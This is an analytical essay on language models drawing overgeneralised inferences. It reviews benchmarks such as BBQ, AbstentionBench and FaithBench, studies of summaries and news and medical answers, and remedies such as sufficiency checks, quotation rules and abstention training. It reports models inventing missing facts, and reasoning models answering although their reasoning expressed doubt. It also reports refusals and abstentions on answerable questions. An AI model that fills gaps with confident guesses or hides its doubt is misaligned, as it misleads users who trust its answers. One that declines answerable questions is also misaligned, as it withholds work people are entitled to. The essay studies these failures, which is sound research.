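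A model that reads the short story and names the 78-year-old is making an overgeneralised inference, with almost no other error involved. Memory does tend to get worse with age, but the story gives no evidence about this person's memory. Parrish and colleagues similarly note that older adults have more trouble hearing on average, but that this doesn't justify assuming that one person in a story does. Other stereotypes in the test, such as the one about Jewish people and greed, have no such basis, so the general premise is false as well. BBQ therefore comes closer than the claim-checking benchmarks to isolating the error, but it also counts inferences from false premises.

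Someone could use base rates to object to the official answer. "Who was forgetful?" implies that exactly one of the two organisers was. Suppose 20% of 78-year-olds and 5% of 22-year-olds are forgetful. The chance that only the older organiser is forgetful is then 0.20 × 0.95 = 19%, and the chance that only the younger one is forgetful is 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. Given that exactly one of them is forgetful, the chance that it is the older one is 19/23, or about 83%. BBQ has no option for giving this probability. Some of its questions ask who was "probably" or "likely" to blame, and the older person is a reasonable answer to those if the rates are real.

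But people mostly agree with the official answers. Each scenario has four kinds of question, and the researchers kept a scenario only if at least four out of five raters agreed with the official answer to a sample question of each kind. New raters then gave the official answer 95.7% of the time on a random sample of 300 questions.

### The bias score

Accuracy alone doesn't show which way a model's errors lean, so Parrish and colleagues also calculate a bias score. Let *b* be the share of answers that fit the stereotype, out of all the answers that name a person. Saying that the 78-year-old was forgetful fits it, and so does saying that the 22-year-old was not. The scores are

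longer stories: 2*b* − 1

short stories: (1 − accuracy) × (2*b* − 1)

A score of 100% means every answer fits the stereotype, −100% that every answer goes against it, and 0 that the answers don't lean either way. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about short stories. It correctly chooses "unknown" for 60, follows the stereotype for 30 and goes against it for 10. Then *b* is 30/40, 2*b* − 1 is 0.5, and the score is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%.

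Parrish and colleagues tested five models that predate ChatGPT. None got more than 67.5% of the short-story questions right. Between 56% and 77% of the wrong answers fitted the stereotype, and the share was highest for UnifiedQA, the most capable model. UnifiedQA scored about the same when the researchers left out the story and gave it only the question. In one scenario about two students' dormitory rooms, it named the obese student as the sloppy one 80% of the time and never named the other student, although this result comes from only 72 questions. Its answers about Black people leaned more towards the stereotype about crime than towards those about anger and violence.

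Specific evidence removed most of the bias. With the longer stories, the models were usually right even when the answer went against the stereotype. Overall, they were still up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when the answer fitted the stereotype, and for most models the gap was over 5 points on questions about gender.

Developers still use BBQ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, includes it among the tests of bias and integrity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes results on usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity as broadly comparable to those of Claude Opus 5. That judgment combines many tests, so it gives no rate for overgeneralised inference.

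Refusals can make BBQ scores misleading in either direction. If a model answers "I can't make judgments about people's ages" to every question, and the grader counts this as "unknown", the model gets a perfect score on the short stories without having recognised that evidence was missing. It scores zero on the longer stories, although it has shown no bias.

Partial refusal is harder to spot. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 questions about longer stories and gets 78 of the other 80 right. Its accuracy is 78% if refusals count as errors and 97.5% if the grader leaves them out. Readers could mistake the lower score for a sign of confusion or bias, and they couldn't tell from the higher one that the model had refused any questions.

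A bias score near zero has a similar weakness, because a model that picks answers at random will also get one. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), which uses BBQ to study "vacuous neutrality" in small models, reports a measure of usefulness alongside the bias scores for this or a similar reason. Parrish and colleagues themselves warn against treating a low score as proof that a model is unbiased.

### "Their son"

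An unsupported inference in a summary can be a single word. In one written chat, Greg tells Betsy that he has to work late and asks her to pick up Johnny. Betsy replies that she is working late too, and that Tuesdays are his days at the kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", although neither Greg nor Betsy says this in the chat.

Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, call this "circumstantial inference", a conclusion drawn from circumstantial rather than direct evidence in the conversation. They had GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a small open model, summarise everyday dialogues. Two linguists marked every passage in the summaries that the dialogue contradicted or didn't support, and one of the researchers sorted these passages by type.

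About 23% of GPT-4's summaries of conversations had at least one such passage. Earlier researchers found errors in fewer than 5% of a GPT model's news summaries. People in a conversation leave out what they both already know, so a model summarising a conversation has more gaps to fill than one summarising a news story.

Circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of the two language models' errors, but only 1% of those by BART, an older model that developers had trained specifically to summarise. These are shares of different totals, but BART would have had to make 38 times as many errors to produce the same number of circumstantial inferences. More than half of the older models' errors were logical ones, such as a wrong verb or a misplaced "not". (It would be wrong to multiply 38% by 23% to get a rate for GPT-4, because the 38% counts errors rather than summaries and includes Alpaca's.)

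Some of these inferences have good support. Two adults who take turns collecting a child from kindergarten are far more likely to be his parents than two adults chosen at random, so the chat itself contains evidence for "their son". The support is weaker in another example, where Peyton has been asking Cameron to bring a video game and Cameron answers, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter. "Honey" would suit a husband or wife equally well, so the summary may depend on the assumption that people who ask for video games are usually children. Because the category covers both kinds of inference, 38% is an upper limit on the share of errors that came from this kind of overgeneralisation.

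### Why detectors miss it

Ferracane and colleagues also tested programs that look for unsupported statements in summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a program's accuracy on faulty summaries and its accuracy on sound ones, so guessing scores 50%.

| Detector | Summaries by older models | Summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Best detector based on questions or entailment | 51% | 50% |
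| ChatGPT, asked whether the summary is consistent | 73% | 60% |
| ChatGPT, asked about each type of error separately, with examples | 76% | 70% |

The detectors in the top row either generate questions about the summary and look for the answers in the dialogue, or judge whether the dialogue entails the summary. Neither method did better than guessing. ChatGPT did better, but its advantage was smaller on the newer models' summaries, which contained the circumstantial inferences.

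These inferences are probably hard to detect because the names and events match the dialogue and the added detail fits them. A detector that is itself a language model will also tend to find the detail plausible, for the same reasons that the summarising model added it. The bottom row supports this explanation. ChatGPT found notably more of these inferences when the researchers gave it a separate prompt that defined circumstantial inference and told it to look only for that. Even so, the best method was poor at locating errors of any type, with an F1 score of 33 out of 100 for identifying the exact words at fault.

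Ferracane and colleagues consider many such inferences reasonable in a summary of a casual chat, where "their son" helps the reader and does little harm if it is wrong. But they warn that it is more serious to infer from a doctor's conversation with a patient about blood sugar that the patient has diabetes. The patient might have had a routine test, and the next doctor to read the note might treat the inference as a diagnosis.

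Model rankings can change depending on whether such additions count as errors. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had people label 660 summaries by ten models. They called an unsupported statement "benign" if common sense, general knowledge or reasoning supported it well enough for a reader to accept. When only "unwanted" statements were counted, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries had a problem, the fourth-lowest rate. Including disputed and benign statements raised its rate to 84% and dropped it to joint seventh. GPT-4o's rate rose from 39% to 66%.

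These rates are far higher than a user would see, because the researchers chose passages whose summaries had divided the automatic detectors. That also makes it unsurprising that the best detector had a balanced accuracy of only 58%. The human labellers disagreed a good deal about which statements were benign or questionable, even after discussing them. A benign statement may be a sound inference or a true fact that the passage doesn't mention, so this label doesn't isolate overgeneralised inference either.

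### A reporter's questions about TikTok

Journalists have less room for benign additions because they need a source for every claim. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that searches a user's documents and cites them, five questions, ranging from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a narrow one about details of particular court cases. Each tool answered using 10, 100 and then all 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which accepted at most 100.

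Of the 40 answers, 12 (30%) contained at least one error. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% (2 of 15) for NotebookLM. The paper gives the counts as 6 of 15 for ChatGPT and 4 of 10 for Gemini, but these counts seem to be swapped, because ChatGPT gave only 10 answers. The paper's other figures are consistent with a swap. It reports averages of 4 errors per faulty answer for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. With 6 faulty answers from Gemini, 2 from NotebookLM and 4 from ChatGPT, the total is 36 errors, and the five most serious make up 14% of them, as the paper states.

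Most of the errors were unsupported interpretations rather than invented facts, although several answers did contain made-up quotations. Hagar and colleagues describe two common patterns:

- **Describing the source:** the tool says that an article was "written for a general audience" or that a filing was meant for lawyers, although nothing in the document says so.
- **Losing the speaker:** a senator's opinion at a hearing becomes a plain statement that TikTok is dangerous.

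The descriptions of sources look like overgeneralised inference. Most news articles are written for a general audience, and a model could assume this of a particular article without any evidence from the text. Leaving out who made a claim is a different error, because the claim is in the document and the tool only presents it as more certain than it was. Hagar and colleagues don't count the two patterns separately, so their study gives no rate for either.

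One researcher marked all the answers, which matters more here than it would for wrong dates because careful readers could easily disagree about whether an interpretation goes too far. The sample is also small. If all three tools were equally reliable and the answers were independent, NotebookLM would do this well by luck about 7% of the time. Hagar and colleagues present the results as a guide to the kinds of error journalists will meet rather than as precise rates.

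### Medical questions without a right option

Many medical symptoms have one common cause and several rare ones, so a model that lacks the fact needed to tell them apart might name the common one. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, set out to test how models behave when clinical information is uncertain or missing. They took 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and asked five models to answer each one and rate their confidence from 0 to 1.

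One experiment added warnings to the questions but otherwise left them unchanged. The strongest warning said that there might not be enough information for a fully certain diagnosis and told the model to answer cautiously if unsure. The warnings hardly affected accuracy. GPT-5 got 83% right without a warning and 84% with the strongest one, and its average confidence fell from 81% to 80%.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues treat this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but the warnings removed nothing from the questions, so a model that could answer them before could still answer them afterwards. GPT-5's confidence also already matched its accuracy closely. The other models were overconfident throughout. Mistral 7B was right half the time, but its average confidence was at least 97%. The warnings did reduce GPT-4o-mini's confident errors, from 25% of the questions to 16%.

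In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted only that choice as correct.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Chose a wrong option | Wrong, with confidence above 80% | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 62% | 43% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 63% | 42% | 87% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 76% | 76% | nearly 100% |
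| GPT-5 | 19% | 81% | 19% | 69% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 16% | 84% | 83% | 97% |

(The paper prints 79.8% for LLaMA's wrong choices, which can't be right because it is lower than the share of confident wrong choices. The 84% here is what remains after the abstentions.)

GPT-5 chose a wrong option more often than GPT-4o, but with much lower confidence. Its average confidence was 12 percentage points lower than on the original questions, while LLaMA's was 6 points higher. LLaMA's stated confidence also had little to do with the probabilities it computed. On average, it gave its chosen option a probability of 28%, barely above the 25% that an even split over four options would give, but reported 97% confidence.

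Every fact about the patient is still in the question, so the experiment doesn't test how models handle missing clinical information. A model that worked out the right diagnosis but couldn't find it among the options would need to say "none of these", because "insufficient information" would be false. A student in a real exam might well pick the closest remaining option instead. The results show that models often commit to an answer when they shouldn't, but not that they do so by relying on what is common. To test that, researchers could delete the one symptom or test result that points to a rare disease and count how often the model names the common one.

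### Questions that nobody could answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of missing information. It combines 20 question sets, including BBQ, and has more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. In one, the user wants to know how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. Others have a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer.

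The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Expressing uncertainty or pointing out the problem counts as abstaining. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Making a model larger had almost no effect. Another language model graded the answers and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

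The best-known finding comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, who compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and abstention fell even on maths and science questions, where reasoning training is meant to help. The researchers made some of the maths questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. The reasoning models often made up the missing numbers and solved the resulting problem.

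Letting the reasoning model s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions but no better, and sometimes worse, at declining to answer unanswerable ones. Its reasoning often expressed doubt that its final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap in other reasoning models, which registered internally that a problem was unsolvable but answered it anyway.

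The cause may be training that rewards answers a computer can check, since such training includes few unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues tested one open model, Tülu 3, at successive stages of its training. Abstention fell at the stage that used these rewards. Earlier stages had mostly improved it, but on questions whose context lacked a key detail, it dropped sharply as soon as the model began learning from example answers. This exception matters here because an overgeneralised inference also fills in a missing detail.

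The evidence on reasoning is narrower than the headline figure suggests. It comes from two pairs of open models, and varying how much OpenAI's o1 reasoned gave mixed results. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025. The benchmark also combines several faults, because it counts both inventing the dog's weight and assuming a typical one as failures to abstain.

### Wrong answers and abstentions in 2026

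More recent figures come from tests of factual recall, which compare how often a model answers wrongly with how often it admits that it doesn't know. AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports accuracy separately from a "non-hallucination rate". The second measure looks only at the questions a model didn't get right, which makes it easy to misread. Here are two invented models answering 100 questions each:

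| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Model B | 20 | 24 | 56 | 30% |

Model B has a lower hallucination rate than Model A but gives more wrong answers, because there are many more questions it can't answer. Model A is more likely to guess when it lacks the fact, which is the tendency that matters for overgeneralised inference.

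The strongest models of 2026 can resemble Model A. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy and the best overall score on AA-Omniscience, but ranked 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it could have admitted ignorance. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* puts Claude Opus 5's hallucination rate at 50% and attributes it to the model answering more often when uncertain. If the figure uses the same measure, it counts wrong answers as a share of the questions Opus 5 failed to get right, not of all its answers.

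None of these figures shows whether the model misremembered a fact, invented it or guessed it from what is typical, so none measures how often models overgeneralise.

Newer models don't always abstain more. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. On questions like these, a user who minds a wrong answer more than a missing one would have been better off with Mythos 5.

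## What reduces the error, and at what cost?

Judging a remedy requires knowing how many wrong answers it prevents and how many right answers it loses. Several studies give enough data to calculate both, but none counts overgeneralised inferences separately from other errors.

### Checking whether the text is enough

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, proposed checking whether the retrieved text contains the information needed for a definite answer before relying on an answer drawn from it. They call such a text sufficient. The check uses only the question and the text, so it works even when nobody knows the right answer.

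Two of the same researchers, Rashtchian and Juan (2025), give an example in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*. The question is which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its code. A passage explaining what a 404 error is and why it occurs is on topic but insufficient, because it doesn't name a laboratory.

Another example from the paper is closer to overgeneralised inference. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is insufficient for saying where Bob was born. The standard does allow inferences that are almost certain. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for saying which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but it becomes sufficient if the text adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

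To automate the check, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro list the smaller questions it would need to answer, including any about assumptions hidden in the main question. The model answered each one, then judged whether the text was sufficient. With one worked example in the prompt, it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. From the published precision and recall, we can estimate that it wrongly judged about 4 of roughly 50 insufficient texts to be sufficient.

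The researchers also had five models answer these questions. The table covers the 52 questions with insufficient text.

| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 32 | 8 (15%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4 | 38 | 10 (19%) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 5 | 29 | 18 (35%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 28 | 19 (37%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 26 | 21 (40%) |

Even when the text was sufficient, the models answered between 3% (Claude) and 25% (Gemma) of the questions wrongly, and a sufficiency check can't catch these errors.

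Retrieval can make a model less likely to abstain. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma's rate of wrong answers rose from 10% with no text to 66% with insufficient text. The 10% seems to cover all the questions and the 66% only those with insufficient text, so harder questions may explain part of the rise.

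Withholding every answer when the text is insufficient would lose many right answers. On three larger sets of questions, the leading models still answered correctly 35 to 62% of the time when the text was insufficient. They had sometimes learned the answer in training or could fill a small gap in the text, and on yes-or-no questions a guess has an even chance of being right.

Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the language model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct. A simple statistical model predicted the risk of an error from both, and the system withheld answers above a chosen level of risk. This raised the share of given answers that were right by 2 to 10% compared with using the language model's confidence alone. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on one dataset, the gain was over 5% when the system answered about 70% of the questions, or roughly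 three fewer wrong answers per 100 questions asked. The label did not improve the results for Gemma on the hardest dataset.

Teaching the model to abstain worked badly here. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, after changing the answers to "I don't know" for the 400 questions whose text was insufficient to answer them. On one test, the model's wrong answers rose from 59% to 75% and its abstentions fell from 12% to 2%. Kang and colleagues had more success with such relabelling, but they applied it to questions the model didn't know the answer to, whether or not the text was insufficient.

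### Searching again for the missing part

A sufficiency check can also direct a further search. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, describe a Google product that works this way. In their example, a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds only the medications and diet, so the checker reports that allergies are missing and suggests searching for "rashes" or "adverse events". The system then searches again before it writes an answer.

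The announcement reports accuracy up to 34% higher than with ordinary retrieval. On 824 questions that required several steps, the system answered 90% correctly even when it had to choose among four document collections. The documents contained the answers to these questions, so the result doesn't show what the system does when no document has the answer. This limitation matters for the trafficking question, especially since GPT-4o gave more wrong verdicts on invented news, as well as more right ones, when it used search.

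### Requiring a quotation before a verdict

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) includes an answer that a quotation rule should catch. GPT-5.4, which could search the web, was asked whether any publicly reported system had passed 90% on a coding test by June 2025. It found scores of about 85% but answered "Yes", reasoning that progress was rapid and a score above 90% was "more likely than not". That might be a reasonable forecast, but the question was about what had already happened, so a "Yes" needed a published score above 90%.

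The simplest safeguard is a fixed rule. *VeriTrail* (2025), a system for tracing claims to their sources, marks a claim "Not Fully Supported" whenever its search for evidence selects no sentence. Software applies this label without a model's judgment, so a claim with no evidence can't be accepted just because it seems likely.

Pavlíček and colleagues tested a more demanding procedure in their comparison of fact-checkers on fixed evidence:

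1. Two copies of a model propose findings for or against the claim, each with a quotation.
2. Software checks that the quotation appears in the cited passage.
3. Another copy judges what the quotation establishes, without seeing which side proposed it.
4. Software derives a verdict from the accepted findings, or abstains if there are none.

The table compares this with a single reading by the same model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, on 300 claims.

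| | Single reading | Quotation procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Firm verdicts | 203 | 166 |
| Share of firm verdicts that were right | 75% | 78% |
| Right on 45 "not enough evidence" claims | 33 | 34 |
| Right on all 300 claims | 186 | 164 |
| Tokens processed per claim | 3,754 | 17,244 |

The procedure hardly helped on the "not enough evidence" claims, where an overgeneralised inference would do the most harm. It also abstained on 63 claims that the single reading had got right. When the researchers withheld the proper evidence, the single readings and the versions of the procedure they tested both still reached verdicts on 7 to 14% of claims.

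The researchers also tried using the procedure's verdict when it reached one and the single reading's verdict otherwise. This got 195 claims right, but reading the evidence five times and taking a majority vote got 196 at a similar cost. The combination also keeps the single reading's verdict whenever the procedure abstains, even if the evidence doesn't support that verdict.

In their other study, Pavlíček and colleagues used software to cancel verdicts that lacked a matching passage or failed other checks. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the sentence that refuted this and reasoned correctly, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The software found no supporting passage, so it changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was still wrong but less misleading.

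On the 100 AVeriTeC claims, these rules lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%. They had little chance to help, because "not enough evidence" was the right verdict for only seven claims. But across all the datasets, the system wrongly withheld a verdict on 34 claims that the evidence settled. In 33 of these cases the model had the full evidence, and in 18 of those the rules had overturned its verdict.

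### Real quotations that fall short

A genuine quotation can fail to support a claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested this with clinical claims that models had to back with word-for-word quotations. When a claim had at least one genuine quotation, another language model judged the support for it by a strict and a lenient standard.

| Model | Supported, strict standard | Supported, lenient standard |
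|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62% | 99.5% |

The gap suggests that most quotations had some bearing on the claim but many didn't cover all of it. GPT-5.4-mini's claims met the strict standard 77% of the time when they had fewer than 25 words and 52% when they had 35 or more. Splitting long claims into shorter ones may help, although GPT-5-mini's rate barely changed with length.

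The wording of the check matters too. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that models often accepted legal citations because the cited page was on the right topic. A revised prompt had the model check whether that particular page supported the claim and whether any quoted words appeared there. The prompt also barred the model from writing that a page "expressly states" something unless the words or a close paraphrase were on it, and included an example of a wrong page from the right court case.

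With the stricter prompt, recall on difficult cases rose by 10 to 28 percentage points on one dataset and by 6.5 to 35.5 on another. Recall doesn't measure how many sound citations the prompt rejected. The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change helped most. Matching quoted words explains only part of the gain, since GPT-5 improved by 10.5 points even on cases without quotations.

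This is the best evidence for telling a model to separate what is on the topic from what supports the claim. But neither it nor the tests of quotation rules isolate overgeneralised inference. A suitable test could use paired claims like those about Chicago and the village. It could take the rest of its design from *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025), which keeps the claim and evidence fixed and changes only the instruction, for example by telling the model to pick out the relevant sentences first.

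### Changing the names in the question

McKenna and colleagues had shown that familiar conclusions mislead models about what follows from a premise. Liu and colleagues turned this bias to use in a method they call explicit inductive inference. Suppose the question is whether "George Bush resided in Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The method has these steps:

1. The model labels the type of each name, here a person and a place.
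2. It replaces the names with others of the same type for which it believes the premise is true, such as "Beyoncé resided in Texas". It usually produces about ten versions.
3. It judges whether each new premise entails the matching conclusion, such as "Beyoncé is a politician from Texas".
4. Software averages the scores.

The model may still judge each version by whether its conclusion is true. But it now believes every premise, so a rule that holds should produce only true conclusions. This rule produces the false conclusion that Beyoncé is a politician, so it fails.

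The researchers compared this with asking about the original names and with replacing names with their types, as in "person X resided in location Y". On their scale, a score of 0 is no better than always answering "yes" and 100 is perfect.

| Model and method | All pairs | Pairs where familiarity misleads | Pairs where familiarity helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original names | 24 | 0 | 82 |
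| GPT-3.5, types | 26 | 0.5 | 69 |
| GPT-3.5, alternatives | 36 | 10 | 56 |
| Llama 3 70B, original names | 37 | 0 | 81 |
| Llama 3 70B, types | 35 | 2 | 70 |
| Llama 3 70B, alternatives | 51 | 24 | 70 |

Types barely changed the overall scores. The alternatives raised them by 12 and 14 points, and even one alternative helped. But scores fell on the pairs where familiarity favoured the right answer, and stayed low where it favoured the wrong one. The method also needs about a dozen model calls instead of one, and it strengthened the bias towards common wording because the model tended to choose well-known names.

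Liu and colleagues tested only these two models, so we can't tell from their results whether newer ones would benefit. Reasoning models show much less belief bias on syllogisms, which suggests that they would benefit less.

The method could make the error worse on the trafficking question. If the model replaced the town with others it had read about, it might choose towns where arrests had made the news, and the average would favour an arrest. Choosing replacements at random from a list of towns or residents should work better, but no study here has tested that.

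### Rewarding abstention and honest confidence

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning. Across several models and datasets, the size of that reward controlled the balance between accuracy and false answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains models to answer or abstain with different penalties for errors, so that a hospital could choose a more cautious version than a quiz website.

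*Honesty over Accuracy* contrasts this with a method called RLCR, which trains the model to state its confidence and uses a reward based on the Brier score. That score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose the chance of an arrest in a town is 2%. A model that says 2% has an average penalty of

0.02 × (1 − 0.02)² + 0.98 × 0.02² ≈ 0.02

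If a model assigns a 60% probability to a rare event, its average squared-error penalty is about 0.36. A reward based on this penalty discourages calling a rare event "probable", but a model can still score well using base rates alone.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares training the answering model with training a separate selector that decides which answers to show. The researchers used Qwen3-14B, an open model, and treated an answer as worth giving only if confidence reached a set threshold, either 65% or 85%. They trained the selector on 8,000 of the model's earlier answers, marked right or wrong. This table gives the results per 100 trivia questions, calculated from the published averages and rounded.

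| Method | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the required confidence in the prompt | 45 | 34 | 21 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of four variants | 22 | 6 | 72 |
| Filter using the original model's confidence | 16 | 5 | 80 |
| Trained selector | 26 | 4 | 69 |

The selector gave about as few wrong answers as the filter and ten more right ones. Training three versions of it took less than two hours, while the twelve reinforcement learning runs took nearly 24 hours. The differences between the reinforcement learning variants changed from run to run, so they were inconclusive.

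One possible reason is that this kind of training compares several attempts at the same question. If every attempt gives an answer, they all receive the same penalty for answering, so it cancels out. The model gets a direct signal about the penalty only when some attempts abstain and others answer.

The selector did much worse on NQ-Open, a different set of questions, where it gave about five right and four wrong answers per 100 questions. At the required levels of confidence, always abstaining would have scored higher. This was partly due to errors in the automatic grading. A reviewer checked 150 responses and found that 40 were right but had been marked wrong. Even after these were corrected, the results didn't show that the selector was better than always abstaining.

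### Switching off attention heads

A model's attention heads are small components that pass information from one token to another. In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to find the heads behind confident errors and switch them off.

The researchers sorted a model's answers into four groups by whether they were right and whether the model gave them at least 50% probability. For each group, they put an adjustable gate on every attention head and tested which heads the model needed to produce those answers. They then listed the heads that supported confident errors, added those that didn't support confident right answers, and switched off only the six to eight highest-ranked heads. The procedure typically needed fewer than 50 example questions.

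This table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on four multiple-choice tests. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The comparison method, temperature scaling, adjusts the model's confidence without changing its answers.

| Test | Accuracy, before and after | Calibration error, temperature scaling | Calibration error, heads switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
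| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.1% → 61.2% | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 57.5% → 57.7% | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 68.3% → 67.0% | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 73.6% → 73.1% | 12.0 | 9.6 |

The model still gave about as many wrong answers. Better-calibrated confidence helps only if the system uses it to decide which answers to withhold or qualify. The method was also less specific than its aim suggests, because calibration improved more for right answers with low confidence than for confident errors.

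Cruder versions of this method sharply reduced accuracy. When Ren and colleagues switched off all the heads that supported confident errors, Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Many of those heads evidently also help produce right answers. The tests covered only three small models and multiple-choice questions. Like the remedy for overshadowed words, this method requires access to more than the model's finished answers.

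### What caution costs

The published results allow a rough comparison of gains and losses. The rows for insufficient text assume a perfect sufficiency check.

| Change | Wrong answers avoided | Right answers lost | Right answers lost per wrong one avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding answers on insufficient text, Gemini 1.5 Pro (52 questions) | 21 | 5 | 0.2 |
| The same rule, GPT-4o (52 questions) | 8 | 12 | 1.5 |
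| Adding the selector, Qwen3-14B (per 100 trivia questions) | 30 | 19 | 0.6 |
| Quotation procedure, Qwen 3.5 9B (firm verdicts on 300 claims) | 14 | 23 | 1.6 |

These tests differ too much for us to rank the remedies, but they show that the same rule can work for one model and not another. Gemini usually guessed wrong when the text was insufficient, so making it abstain lost few correct answers. GPT-4o already abstained more often, and most of the answers it did give were right, so the same rule would remove mostly correct answers.

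Losing 1.6 right answers for each wrong one avoided may be worthwhile when the wrong answer would accuse a named man of trafficking, but it isn't in a pub quiz.

Models can also abstain when the text they are given contains enough information to answer. In Joren and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the fewest wrong answers to questions of this kind, but it abstained on 11% of them, more than any other model.

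Strict rules also block sound inferences. A rule that the quotation must name the person would exclude the evidence about the two men who threw bacon at a mosque, and a similar rule would remove "their son" from the summary of Greg and Betsy's chat. A system could keep such inferences if it labelled them and gave the evidence, as in "Johnny is probably their son, since they take turns collecting him from kindergarten." Labelling would help little with the trafficking answer, because the only evidence the system could give is that such arrests are common.

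### Answering the trafficking question

A careful system would combine the better-supported steps when handling the question about the man, the town and last week. None of the studies tested all of these steps together.

The system would first list what a source must establish, which is that police arrested this man in this town during that week on suspicion of trafficking. If the first search found only national figures, the sufficiency check would flag the man, the town and the week as missing. The system would then search the local newspaper, police announcements and court records for his name.

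Before answering "yes", it would need a passage that reported his arrest. Software would confirm that the quoted words were in the source, and a separate check would ask whether they supported every part of the claim. Without such a passage, the verdict would be "not enough evidence", however common the arrests were. If these searches also found nothing, the system could answer:

> I found no evidence that police arrested this man for trafficking last week. I searched the local newspaper, the police department's announcements and the county court's online records, and found no mention of him or of a trafficking arrest in the town that week. This doesn't rule out an arrest, because some are never announced and records can appear late. I estimate from national figures that a town this size has a trafficking arrest in about one week out of fifty, but that isn't evidence about him. The police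 department or the court may be able to confirm whether he was arrested.

The estimate for the town is optional, and the system should leave it out if it has no reliable figures. If the search instead found a report about somebody with the same name, the system should quote it, give any age or address it contains, and say that it can't tell whether this is the same man.
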